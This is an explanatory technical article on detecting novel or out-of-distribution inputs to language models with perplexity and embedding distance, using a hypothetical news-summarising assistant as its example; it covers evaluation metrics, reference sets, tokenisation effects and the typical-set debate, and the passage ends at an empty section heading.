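# Detecting Novel Inputs to Language Models with Perplexity and Embedding Distance

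## What makes a text new to a language model

Novelty detection means deciding whether an input differs from the inputs a system already knows. For language models, researchers measure a text's unfamiliarity in two main ways. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the words of the text. Embedding distance measures how far the model's internal representation of the text lies from its representations of familiar texts. The most common version, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how spread out those familiar representations are. Machine learning researchers usually treat both as forms of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

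Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* that developers tend to assume the texts their language software receives in use will come from the same distribution as its training data, but this assumption often fails. A system that detects when a text comes from outside that distribution can decline to answer or pass the text to a person.

Suppose a government office uses an assistant, built on a language model, to summarise news wire reports overnight. The office holds several years of wire reports, and the assistant summarises such reports well. One night a report arrives that begins, "The finance ministry said on Tuesday that all eleven of the country's commercial banks had lost their account records overnight and that no copies survived." The grammar is correct, the attribution is in the usual place, and every word is common, but nothing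 like this has ever happened. The office would want to know whether anything the assistant computes from the text distinguishes it from that night's other reports, such as those on an interest-rate decision and a rail strike.

### What the model computes as it reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The central bank raised interest", nearly all of the probability goes to "rates". The surprisal of the token that actually follows is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so an expected token has a surprisal near zero and an improbable token has a high one. Perplexity combines these values into one number for the whole text.

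While making each prediction, the model also computes a hidden state for every token at every layer. A hidden state is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that encodes the token in its context. Averaging these vectors over a text gives a single vector, the text's embedding. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, averaged the last-layer hidden states from the part of a summarisation model that reads the input, and compared the result with the embeddings of the articles in the model's training data.

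Perplexity and embedding distance both depend on what the training data contained. The model has seen little or nothing written after its training cutoff, the date when those data end. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained before 2023, which may assign a higher probability to Paris Saint-Germain than to Inter Miami when asked which team Lionel Messi plays for.

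An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source or process than the reference set, the collection of texts that count as familiar. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a text as OOD when its probability under the familiar distribution falls below some small value. The two definitions can disagree about rare texts from a familiar source. A table of harness-racing results from the usual wire service is rare, so its probability may fall below that value even though its source has not changed. For this reason, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outliers from OOD inputs. Mathematics also doesn't settle which distribution counts as familiar. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves that choice to the application, so the office has to decide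 for the news assistant.

Nobody can compute the true probability of a news report, so a detector instead gives each text a novelty score, which should rise as the text becomes less like the reference set, and flags texts that score above a threshold. Hofmann and colleagues note that the score should ideally rank texts in the same order as their true probabilities would. A threshold requires only this ranking, so the score need not be a probability.

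### Three meanings of "new"

Calling a text new can mean that it is unlike the reference set, that the event it describes is more recent than the training data or has no parallel in it, or that the model will handle the text badly. Each of these can occur without the others, so a single number cannot measure them all.

A text can be unlike the reference set and still be easy for a model to handle. A word-for-word transcript of a man telling the story of the Titanic in broad Doric, the dialect of north-east Scotland, looks like no wire report, but the story appears many times in the training data, and a capable model would probably summarise the transcript without trouble. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) trained one model to predict the text of film reviews and another to label those reviews positive or negative, then tested both on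 Yelp reviews of businesses. The first model's perplexity separated the Yelp reviews from the film reviews almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation). The second model labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, against 93.8% of the film reviews. A system that rejected every text with high perplexity would therefore have discarded mostly correct labels.

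The bank report, by contrast, describes a new event in ordinary prose, and a summariser can shorten it without knowing about earlier banking disasters. The office cares about events of a kind that the training data do not contain. Almost everything on the wire happened after the model's training cutoff, so a detector that fired on every such event would flag almost every report. That would include last night's football, even though the training data contain thousands of similar matches.

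Whether such an event also causes errors depends on the task. In January 2026, hours after the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, a journalist at *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. According to the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, ChatGPT and Perplexity (a search product, unrelated to the measure) got the news wrong, while Claude and Google did not. ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen." *Wired* attributed the error to the training cutoff, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. The Columbia Journalism Review doubted this explanation. If the cutoff were the real limit, it argued, the answers would have been consistently out of date, and researchers at the Tow Center, which studies digital journalism, did not observe that. The summariser has an easier task than a chatbot that answers without looking the event up,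 because the bank report is in its input and it doesn't have to recall anything.

A text can also look ordinary and still be hard for the model. The SlashGear article *4 Simple Questions ChatGPT Still Can't Answer* describes a study that altered the old riddle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. In the altered version, the boat has three secure, separate compartments, which removes the difficulty, but ChatGPT ignored them. Newer models may well get this one right. The altered text is so close to the familiar riddle that a detector with everyday questions as its reference set would be unlikely to flag it, and the same closeness leads the model to the stock answer. The news assistant could have the same trouble with a routine jobs report whose ninth paragraph corrects the figure in its first.

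In practice the three kinds of newness often occur together, so people confuse them. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists unfamiliar vocabulary, style and structure among the things that can raise perplexity and lower accuracy at once, though it adds that large models handle mild changes fairly well. Sometimes even a mild change causes failures. When Ren and colleagues trained a summariser on BBC articles and gave it articles from CNN, a common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted". The articles did not need to contain anything unprecedented to cause this, since they came from a different news outlet than the training data.

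Working mostly with image classifiers, Li and colleagues argue that neither embedding distance nor a classifier's uncertainty measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Embedding distance measures whether the input's features are far from those in training, and uncertainty measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label fits. In one demonstration, they trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

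A language model trained to predict the next word across much of the web probably learns far more distinctions than a three-way classifier, so the overlap should be less drastic. But a low novelty score may still mean either that a text is familiar or that the representation leaves out whatever is new about it, and the office cannot tell which from the score alone.

### How far the text has moved, and in what respect

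Researchers grade inputs by how far they depart from the reference set. The term "near OOD" came into use in work on images around 2020, and *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) explains that near cases are hard because they usually share both subject matter and style with the training data. Ren and colleagues applied the distinction to text. With BBC articles as the reference, they classed articles from CNN, the Daily Mail and a collection of 38 major news publications as near shift, and Reddit stories and chat dialogues as far shift. They checked this intuitive grouping by counting how many short word sequences each collection shared with the others. The labels depend on the reference set, so BBC articles would be far shift for a model whose reference set is chat logs.

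There is no natural border between inputs that are near to familiar data and inputs that are far from it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) grades subsets of a large image collection by how much they differ from the familiar images in content and, separately, in style. Most detectors' AUROC rose by nearly 40% from the smallest difference in content to the largest. They did best when the content differed greatly and the style only slightly, so a change in style made it harder for them to detect a change in content.

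Arora, Huang and He formally distinguish style from content in text by splitting the features of an input into two groups. Background features have the same distribution whatever the correct label is, while the distribution of semantic features varies with the label. When a sentiment classifier moves from film reviews to book reviews, "book" replaces "movie" but "best" and "beautifully" keep their meaning, so the shift is one of style. When a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, the content has shifted. Other authors call a shift in style a covariate, background or non-semantic shift, and a shift in content a semantic shift.

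The distinction matters because a classifier's confidence depends only on the features that bear on the label, so in theory a pure change of style doesn't affect it, while perplexity responds to everything in the text. Arora, Huang and He compared the two on 14 pairs of datasets. Perplexity beat the classifier's confidence on 11 of the 12 pairs that differed mainly in style, but lost on both pairs that differed in content. One of those two closely resembles the news assistant's situation. The familiar texts were HuffPost items from the site's five most frequent categories, and the novel ones came from its other 36 categories. Perplexity reached an AUROC of only 0.602 on this pair, against 0.789 for the classifier.

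The bank report changes the content but not the style, which this evidence suggests is the harder case for perplexity. However, the evidence is old and comes from GPT-2, which is tiny by present standards, and an item from an unfamiliar section of a website is very different from an unprecedented event. Lang and colleagues also define OOD detection, for content, as recognising a class that was absent from the training labels. An editor would file the bank report under business with thousands of others, so it might not count as a content shift under that definition. A detector could therefore do well on benchmarks of unseen categories without having been shown to pick out an important new story within a familiar category.

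### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers commonly compare detectors using two measures, illustrated by the following example. Suppose a detector gives five familiar texts novelty scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and five novel texts scores of 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen novel text scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The toy set has 25 pairs of one novel and one familiar text. The novel text with score 4 outscores three of the familiar texts, those with scores 6 and 7 outscore four each, and those with scores 9 and 10 outscore all five. The novel text therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. The curve plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the share of pairs in which the novel text scores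 higher. Computing AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

FPR95 uses a threshold set so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar texts, and it measures the share of novel texts the detector also accepts. With only five familiar texts, the detector must accept all five, since four would be 80%. It must therefore accept every score up to 8, which lets through the novel texts with scores of 4, 6 and 7 and gives an FPR95 of 60%. One familiar text with a high score is responsible for most of this poor result. If it had scored 5.5 instead of 8, AUROC would have risen to 0.92 and FPR95 would have fallen to 20%.

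A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still let most novel texts pass, even outside toy examples. Hofmann and colleagues found that, for a summariser trained on BBC articles, the Mahalanobis distance detected articles from other news publications with an AUROC of 0.864 but an FPR95 of 64%.

Papers differ on which class they call positive, so readers who compare figures across papers need to check. Lang and colleagues describe the usual convention, in which familiar texts are positive and a false positive is a novel text that the detector labels familiar. Hofmann and colleagues follow it. Ren and colleagues treat novel texts as positive, as do Arora, Huang and He, whose FAR95 is the share of familiar texts that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the novel ones. On the toy scores, catching all five novel texts means flagging every text that scores 4 or more, including the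 familiar texts at 5 and 8, so the error rate is 40%. Under the usual convention, the same detector has an error rate of 60% on the same ten texts. AUROC is safer, because it stays at 0.84 if an author both swaps the classes and reverses the direction of the score, though doing only one of these gives 0.16.

Two questions remain for the office with the news assistant. The first is how well perplexity and embedding distance separate its wire reports from texts that differ only slightly, such as another publisher's account of the same day. Researchers have large test sets for this and can compute both AUROC and FPR95 on them. The second is whether the bank report would raise either score at all. Unprecedented events are too rare to collect in large numbers, so researchers have to test on substitutes, such as reports of events that happened after a model's training cutoff.

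## Choosing the reference texts and the scoring model

The office must first choose which texts to compare the bank report with to judge whether it is new. The nearest candidate is the assistant's past inputs, the several years of wire reports. Another is the fine-tuning data, the extra training examples the developer used to adapt a general model to summarising. The broadest is the pretraining corpus, the huge collection of mostly web text from which the model first learned to predict words.

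### Three references for one news assistant

Suppose the developer fine-tuned the assistant on 20,000 political articles from one newspaper, each with a summary by a journalist. The assistant then receives three texts: a company's quarterly earnings report, a thread of posts on X by a man queueing outside his bank, and the report that eleven banks have lost their records. The table shows how a careful reader who could search all three collections would probably judge each text, which a detector can only approximate.

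| Text | Past wire reports | Fine-tuning articles | Pretraining corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings report | Familiar | New: mostly figures, no politics | Familiar |
| Thread on X | New: the wire never carries threads | New | Familiar |
| Bank report | Familiar prose, new event | Familiar prose, new subject and event | Familiar prose, and similar events in fiction |

The past inputs fit the office's purpose best, because the wire has never carried anything like the bank report. The pretraining corpus fits worst, because it probably includes thrillers in which hackers wipe out a country's banks and contingency plans in which regulators imagine the same thing. The report would closely resemble those texts even though nothing like the event has happened before.

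Fine-tuning data are a suitable reference when the question is instead whether the model will do its job badly. For their summariser, Ren and colleagues used 10,000 of the BBC articles it was fine-tuned on. Some detectors also compare each text with a second, broad background set of web pages.

A narrower set of reference texts makes harmless texts more likely to look new. If the wire service opens a sailing desk, its first regatta report will be new relative to past inputs, but the staff won't want an alarm about it.

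With embedding distance, the office can choose its reference texts, whereas perplexity depends on everything in the scoring model's training data. The office can work around this by comparing the perplexity of tonight's report with the perplexities of past reports. It could also fine-tune a small model on past reports so that it predicts ordinary wire copy well, much as Arora, Huang and He trained one on film reviews.

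### What is familiar to a general-purpose model

Most of these experiments use summarisation and translation models whose training sets are known. Companies keep the training data of general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude secret, so outsiders cannot check whether a text was in them. The data are also so broad that researchers struggle to find texts clearly outside them to train or test a detector. Hofmann and colleagues (February 2026) list both problems as obstacles to extending their work to large language models.

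There is no agreed rule for which phase of a model's training should define familiar text. Developers typically pretrain a model on web text, then train it on example conversations, and then adjust it using feedback on its answers. A news wire report is ordinary relative to the web text but unusual relative to the conversations, so whether it counts as familiar depends on the phase chosen.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, notes that broad pretraining makes many kinds of text more familiar to a model. It adds that a model can look robust only because a benchmark resembles the pretraining data, and then fail when a task's goals or hidden assumptions change. New laws, software tools and dialects also change the inputs a deployed model receives.

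One way around the problem is to train a model on fully known data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain essentially no typing errors, so the researchers could add one typo to each of a chosen share of the words and be confident that the result was new to the model. They could also control the size of the shift by changing that share. But a model trained only on simple stories is a poor guide to one trained on much of the web. A compromise is to use a model trained on public data, such as one of the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile.

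The office can avoid most of this difficulty by using its own past inputs as the reference texts. It then doesn't need to know what was in the training data, because it only checks whether tonight's report differs from earlier reports in the scoring model's representation. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested this approach in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They left the language models unchanged and gave the detectors only familiar texts, without category labels.

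Their results support the approach, with some reservations, and neither of the two tests involved news. One test used short requests to a virtual assistant, and the novel ones asked for services outside the supported categories. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.856 with the smallest version of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and 0.903 with a version about seven times larger. BERT, a much older model, reached 0.791. The other test compared sentences from film reviews with texts from other collections, and BERT scored higher, at 0.965, than all three sizes of Qwen3. A larger model therefore helped detect the difference in content, but size mattered little when the whole source changed.

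### Which model computes the score

The office needs an input's token probabilities to compute perplexity, or its hidden states to compute embedding distance. A model produces both in a single pass over the text, so an office that runs its own assistant can get them with almost no extra computation. Barkley and colleagues computed their score while the model was processing the prompt, before it generated a word. Their more complex detector, a small additional network, added only 5.4 milliseconds on one graphics card. The office could therefore send a suspicious report to an editor before the assistant summarizes it.

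Commercial models give much less access. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which of these models return log probabilities, which are surprisals with the sign reversed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. GPT-5 returns none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, for at most five candidates. Google offered them with Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them with Claude. A survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) still lists Gemini as returning up to 20 candidates, but it relies on API documentation and does not distinguish between individual models. Hsiao's table ends with models released in March 2026, so it does not cover the newest flagships.

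Even the permissive models are unsuitable for scoring an input because their log probabilities cover only the tokens they generate. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its Responses interface, lists an option to include log probabilities with the assistant's messages, but none to return hidden states or log probabilities for input tokens.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports an experiment that put yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o and a smaller version of it and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The paper presents this as a weaker proxy for scoring the supplied text directly. The office could similarly ask a closed model whether the bank report describes something unprecedented, and might well get a sensible answer. But that answer would be a judgement about the event and would not measure how unfamiliar the text was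 to the model.

The usual solution is to run a separate open model for scoring. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that anyone who runs an open model locally can read its token probabilities. vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, has an option that returns the log probability and rank of each token in the prompt, according to *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, documentation from the chip maker FuriosaAI.

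A local scorer also has the advantage of staying the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly for two weeks and found that the log probabilities of its reply fluctuated. Such variation arises partly because a provider processes many customers' requests together and on different machines. They also checked 189 commercial endpoints for lasting shifts every hour for more than four months. At one provider, Fireworks, they detected nine likely changes across 14 endpoints, or about two a year for each endpoint. If an office had set its alarm threshold using such a service, its alarm rate could change for reasons unrelated to the news.

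A separate scorer's score no longer describes the assistant. If the small model's training data end in 2024 and the assistant's in 2026, the scorer will probably assign a much lower probability to the name of a minister appointed in 2025 than the assistant would. This matters more for predicting the assistant's mistakes than for detecting reports unlike the wire's usual ones, which only requires the scorer to treat old and new reports alike.

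### Scoring the report or the summary

A detector can score the report the assistant receives or the summary it writes. Output scores are available only after the assistant has written the summary, but they can show that something went wrong in the writing. Ren and colleagues and Hofmann and colleagues both report output perplexity, which measures how confidently the model wrote its summary, whereas Arora, Huang and He measured how well a model predicted the text it received.

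Output perplexity is the only standard score that users of a closed model may be able to compute, and it performed badly on summaries. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.424 with articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as the novel texts, and Hofmann and colleagues measured 0.417. Both are below chance, so the model tended to be more confident when summarizing the unfamiliar articles than when summarizing the BBC's. Perplexity was more competitive in translation. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a source sentence narrowly constrains its translation, while an article has many equally good summaries, so a model can be uncertain about the wording of a summary even when the article is familiar.

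Results for the Mahalanobis distance conflict on whether the input or the output gives better detection. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.651 from the input and 0.944 from the output. They suggest that poor summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look very different from the reference summaries. Hofmann and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of summariser on the same BBC collection and found 0.690 from the input and 0.627 from the output. They used 100,000 reference texts, compared with Ren and colleagues' 10,000, but it is unclear whether this explains the gap.

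The results for translation are also mixed. Ren and colleagues conclude that input scores work better there, and they do, by small margins, with the version of their distance that subtracts the distance to a background set. With the plain distance, output scores did better on eight of their nine test sets. A developer therefore has to test both input and output scores on the actual task.

For the bank report, scoring the input looks like the better place to start. A competent assistant would write something like "All eleven commercial banks lost their account records overnight, the finance ministry said". Only the meaning of that sentence is unusual, so a score on the output would detect little. An output score would be more useful on a night when the assistant returned a copyright notice instead of a summary.

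### Building the set

The reference set should cover at least a full year, so that budgets, elections and quarterly company results all count as familiar. If the office adds each night's reports automatically, two weeks of coverage of a banking collapse will make banking collapses familiar, and scores for reports about it will fall while the crisis continues. A set with a fixed end date avoids this, but new names and topics will slowly raise the scores of ordinary reports, so somebody has to update it deliberately.

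Dates also matter because of the scoring model's training cutoff. News organisations republish wire reports widely, so reports from before the cutoff may be in the scorer's training data and have low perplexity for that reason alone. Tonight's report can't be in that data, so if the office compares new reports with those older ones, every new report may look slightly novel. For perplexity, the comparison texts should come from after the cutoff wherever the office has enough of them.

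A wire service often sends the same story several times, with corrections and added paragraphs. Twelve versions of one story count twelve times in the reference average. These repeats hardly affect an average over 100,000 texts, but they can badly distort a method that scores a report by its distance to the nearest reference texts. The office should keep one version of each story, or at least keep all versions of a story on the same side of any split.

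The number of texts needed depends on the length of the embedding. Qwen3-4B, the largest model that Barkley and colleagues tried on text, has hidden states of 2,560 numbers. With 2,560 reference texts or fewer, their embeddings have no spread in at least one direction, so the Mahalanobis distance cannot be computed without a correction. A wire that carries 300 reports a night supplies about 110,000 in a year, which is more than enough.

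The office also has to hold some familiar texts out of the reference set and use them to set the threshold, because a detector fits its own reference texts too well. If the embeddings follow a normal distribution, with *d* numbers in each embedding and *N* reference texts, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages about *d* for the reference texts and about *d* × *N* / (*N* − *d*) for new texts from the same source. With 2,560 numbers and 10,000 texts, the averages are about 2,560 and 3,440, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the reference texts would reject almost every ordinary new report. With 100,000 texts, the second average falls to about 2,630, which is much closer but still too high to ignore.

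Hofmann and colleagues set the threshold on familiar texts that the detector has not processed before. The office needs another set of texts for testing, because the threshold will be fitted to the texts used to set it. It should split the reports by whole weeks, because reports from the same evening cover the same events and a random split would put some of them in different sets.

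## Computing perplexity and correcting for texts that are easy to predict

Once the office has a reference set and an open scoring model, it can compute its first novelty score, perplexity. Perplexity is simple to calculate but harder to interpret, because a text can be easy to predict without being familiar.

### From probabilities to perplexity

The probability of each token depends on the tokens before it, so the surprisal of the token at position *t* is

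surprisal = −log₂ *p*(token *t* | tokens 1 to *t* − 1)

With logarithms to base 2, surprisal comes out in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. For a text of *T* tokens,

average surprisal = (sum of the *T* surprisals) / *T*

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal)

Some software uses natural logarithms and raises *e* to the average instead of 2, which gives the same perplexity.

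Suppose a sports report begins "The match was" and continues "postponed because of locusts." The scoring model might give the next five tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| postponed | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| because | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| of | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| locusts | 0.001 | 9.97 |
| . | 0.5 | 1.00 |

The surprisals add up to 14.97 bits, so the average is 2.99 bits a token and the perplexity is 7.96. A model that had to choose among eight equally likely tokens at every step would score about the same. Two thirds of the total comes from "locusts". The other four tokens average 1.25 bits, a perplexity of 2.4.

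Multiplying the five probabilities gives 1 in 32,000, the probability of the whole passage after its opening words. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) defines the likelihood of a text as this product of conditional probabilities. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is the total surprisal with the sign reversed, so a high likelihood corresponds to a low surprisal. Many researchers report likelihoods where others report perplexity.

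### Choices that change the number

Perplexity depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, even when the probability of the text stays the same. Another model might split "locusts" into "loc" and "usts", with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.5. Their product is still 0.001, so the total is still 14.97 bits, but dividing it by six tokens instead of five lowers the perplexity from 7.96 to 5.6. Perplexities from models with different tokenisers are therefore not comparable. Dividing the total by the number of characters avoids this problem. The passage has 30 characters, counting spaces, so it scores 0.5 bits per character under either tokeniser.

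Length matters most when a detector uses a text's total bits instead of its average bits per token. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used long posts from online discussion groups as the familiar texts and single sentences from film reviews as the novel ones. Plain likelihood from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, gave an AUROC of 0.008, which means the novel sentence looked more familiar than the familiar post in about 99% of pairs. They attribute this to length, which could produce most of the effect by itself. A 400-token post at 3 bits a token totals 1,200 bits. A 20-token sentence at 6 bits a token is twice as hard to predict but totals only 120.

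Perplexity adjusts for length, but it is still noisier for short texts. If the surprisals of single tokens have a standard deviation of 3 bits and vary independently, the average over a 25-token headline has a standard deviation of 0.6 bits, against 0.15 for a 400-token report. A headline's average can therefore differ greatly from the reference average by chance. The office should compare each report with reference texts of similar length.

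In addition to this noise, the opening tokens bias the average. A model has little or no context for them, so their surprisal is high whatever the text is about. Suppose the first ten tokens of any report average 8 bits and the rest average 3. A 20-token news flash would then average 5.5 bits and a 500-token report 3.1. Leaving the first tokens out of the average would remove this bias, but news reports usually begin with the most important information, and the opening sentence of the bank report contains everything that makes it remarkable. It is better to put the same short introduction, such as "The following is a news agency report", before every text and score only the tokens after it.

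The amount of context also affects the score later in the text. People usually score a document longer than the model's maximum context length by cutting it into windows. The first tokens of each window then lose the context that helps predict them, so careful users overlap the windows and count only the tokens in the later part of each. A wire report fits easily into one window. The office is more likely to give the model too much context by running the whole night's reports through it in one sequence instead of scoring each report separately. A second report on the bank collapse would then get a low score because the first one was still in the context.

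### Predictable text that is not familiar

Perplexity depends on both how well the model learned texts of a given kind and how much those texts vary. A weather warning made of fixed phrases has low perplexity because only the place names and times change. A text that repeats itself has even lower perplexity. If a transmission fault repeated one garbled line fifty times, the model would soon give each repetition a probability near 1, and the garbled text could have one of the lowest perplexities of all the texts received.

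Some familiar texts are hard to predict. A table of closing share prices may have the same layout every evening, but nobody can predict the last digit of a price. The ten possible digits are equally likely, so each has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, however many such tables the model has seen.

When novel texts are easy to predict, perplexity can rank them as more familiar than the familiar texts. Jesus Tabares Montilla reports an example on the PyPI page for his Python package, *GeoOD*, in a test that treats mathematics problems as familiar and computer code as novel. Perplexity gave an AUROC of 0.352 with the open model LLaMA-3-8B and 0.150 with another, Mistral-7B, because the code was easier to predict than the mathematics. He reports 1.000 with both models for his own method, which uses hidden states. A developer's figures on his own product are weak evidence for it, but the perplexity results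 match those from a longer line of research on images.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) examined the common proposal to train a model to estimate the probability of its training data and reject any input that gets a low value. They trained Glow, an image model that computes exact likelihoods, on photographs of animals and vehicles, and gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured bits per dimension, the average surprisal over the brightness values in an image instead of over tokens. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers only 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the house numbers averaged about 3,300 fewer bits per image, which means the model gave the unfamiliar data higher probability.

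The whole distribution of house-number scores lay on the side of higher likelihood, so a few odd images did not cause the effect. It appeared throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. It also appeared when the familiar images were clothing and the novel ones were handwritten digits (2.958 bits for clothing against 1.833 for digits). Two other kinds of model behaved in the same way, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image one value at a time much as a language model predicts tokens. However, Glow trained on house numbers did not give animals and vehicles a higher likelihood. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) says the pattern appears particularly when the new data are "simpler" than the training data.

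### The typical set

One explanation comes from the geometry of high-dimensional distributions. A Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in each, has its highest density at the origin. The squared distance of a random sample from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The distance is therefore close to the square root of 1,000, which is 31.6, and about 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the origin.

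In a 1000-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density at the origin is about 10^217 times the density at a distance of 31.6, where samples typically land. Samples almost never land near the origin because there is so little volume there. Halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2^1000. A detector that treated high density as familiar would rate the origin the most familiar point, even though the distribution almost never produces samples near it.

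The thin shell where nearly all samples fall is an example of a typical set. In general, a sequence belongs to the typical set if its average surprisal is within a small margin of the entropy, which is the average surprisal of samples from the distribution.

The same thing happens with symbols as with distances. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, with an average surprisal of 0.15 bits per toss. But that sequence has a probability of only about 1 in 10^46. A typical sequence contains about 900 heads and has an average surprisal close to the coin's entropy of 0.47 bits per toss. The garbled line that repeats fifty times is similarly too predictable to be ordinary wire copy.

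In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured that the house numbers were like the origin of the Gaussian. They pointed out that the model trained on animals and vehicles never generated anything like a house number, even though it gave house numbers high likelihood. The model trained on clothing gave an entirely black image the highest density of any input they tried, but it never generated one.

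### Bad estimates and arbitrary scales

The typical-set account treats the model's likelihoods as roughly correct, but Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that they are wrong. The account requires photographs of house numbers to have a positive probability in the true distribution of the animal-and-vehicle collection. But nobody would expect to draw a house number from that collection, even with unlimited draws. If the true probability is zero, a perfect model's likelihoods would separate the two sets completely, so the model's estimate must be wrong. They add that a model can make this mistake even if it generates good images and accurately predicts new images from the familiar collection.

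They also object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. In the Gaussian example, the thin shell and the ball of radius 33 around the origin each contain over 95% of the probability, but only the ball includes the origin, so probability alone does not determine which set should count as familiar.

Researchers still disagree about whether the typical set or estimation error explains the misleading likelihoods. Barkley and colleagues (2026) attribute them to the typical set and do not discuss estimation error. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a generalised typical-set test worked well on the earlier image pairs, and concludes that the likelihood failures on those pairs are not clear evidence of a badly calibrated model. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply to work of this kind that such tests may succeed because they happen to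 correct estimation errors. Both explanations therefore predict good detection results, so those results cannot show which is right.

The argument from zero probability does not help much with the bank report. A wire service could carry a report of eleven failed banks, so its true probability is small but positive, whereas a house number could never belong to a collection of animals and vehicles. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that when novel inputs could also have come from the familiar source, every test makes some errors, even if that source is known perfectly.

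They also prove, more broadly, that no novelty score beats chance against every possible kind of novel input. A score reduces each text to one number, and sources can differ in ways that leave the distribution of that number unchanged. Suppose a thousand routine reports have exactly the same probability under the model. If a faulty wire sends the same one whenever any of the thousand is due, its scores have exactly the same distribution as a healthy wire's. A designer therefore has to decide which kinds of novelty matter.

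Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, reach a similar conclusion even for perfectly estimated densities. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the scale used to describe the data. Stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another loses no information, but it lowers the density where the scale stretches and raises it where the scale shrinks. For almost any distribution, some change of scale makes the density uniform, so that no point looks more or less familiar than another. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change can put the points in nearly any order of density. Since an anomaly should remain an anomaly after a change of scale, they conclude that density alone does not identify one.

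They illustrate this with an image in which most pixels are nearly black and a few are white. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but methods based on the true density flag a particular dark grey instead. The white pixels fall within a tiny range of colours, while the dark ones spread over a range a thousand times as large, so the two groups have the same density.

This argument applies only partly to text. A sequence of tokens has a probability, not a density, so rescaling cannot change it. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not apply directly to discrete data, but they argue that arbitrary choices still enter through decisions about which inputs count as the same, such as tokenisation and the choice of language. "Eleven banks" and "11 banks" describe the same event, but a language model has to split its probability between them. If a fact has 1,024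 equally likely wordings, the choice of wording adds 10 bits of surprisal unrelated to the fact, while a stock phrase adds almost none. Part of any report's surprisal therefore reflects the writer's freedom of phrasing, even under a perfect language model.

### Dividing by a background model

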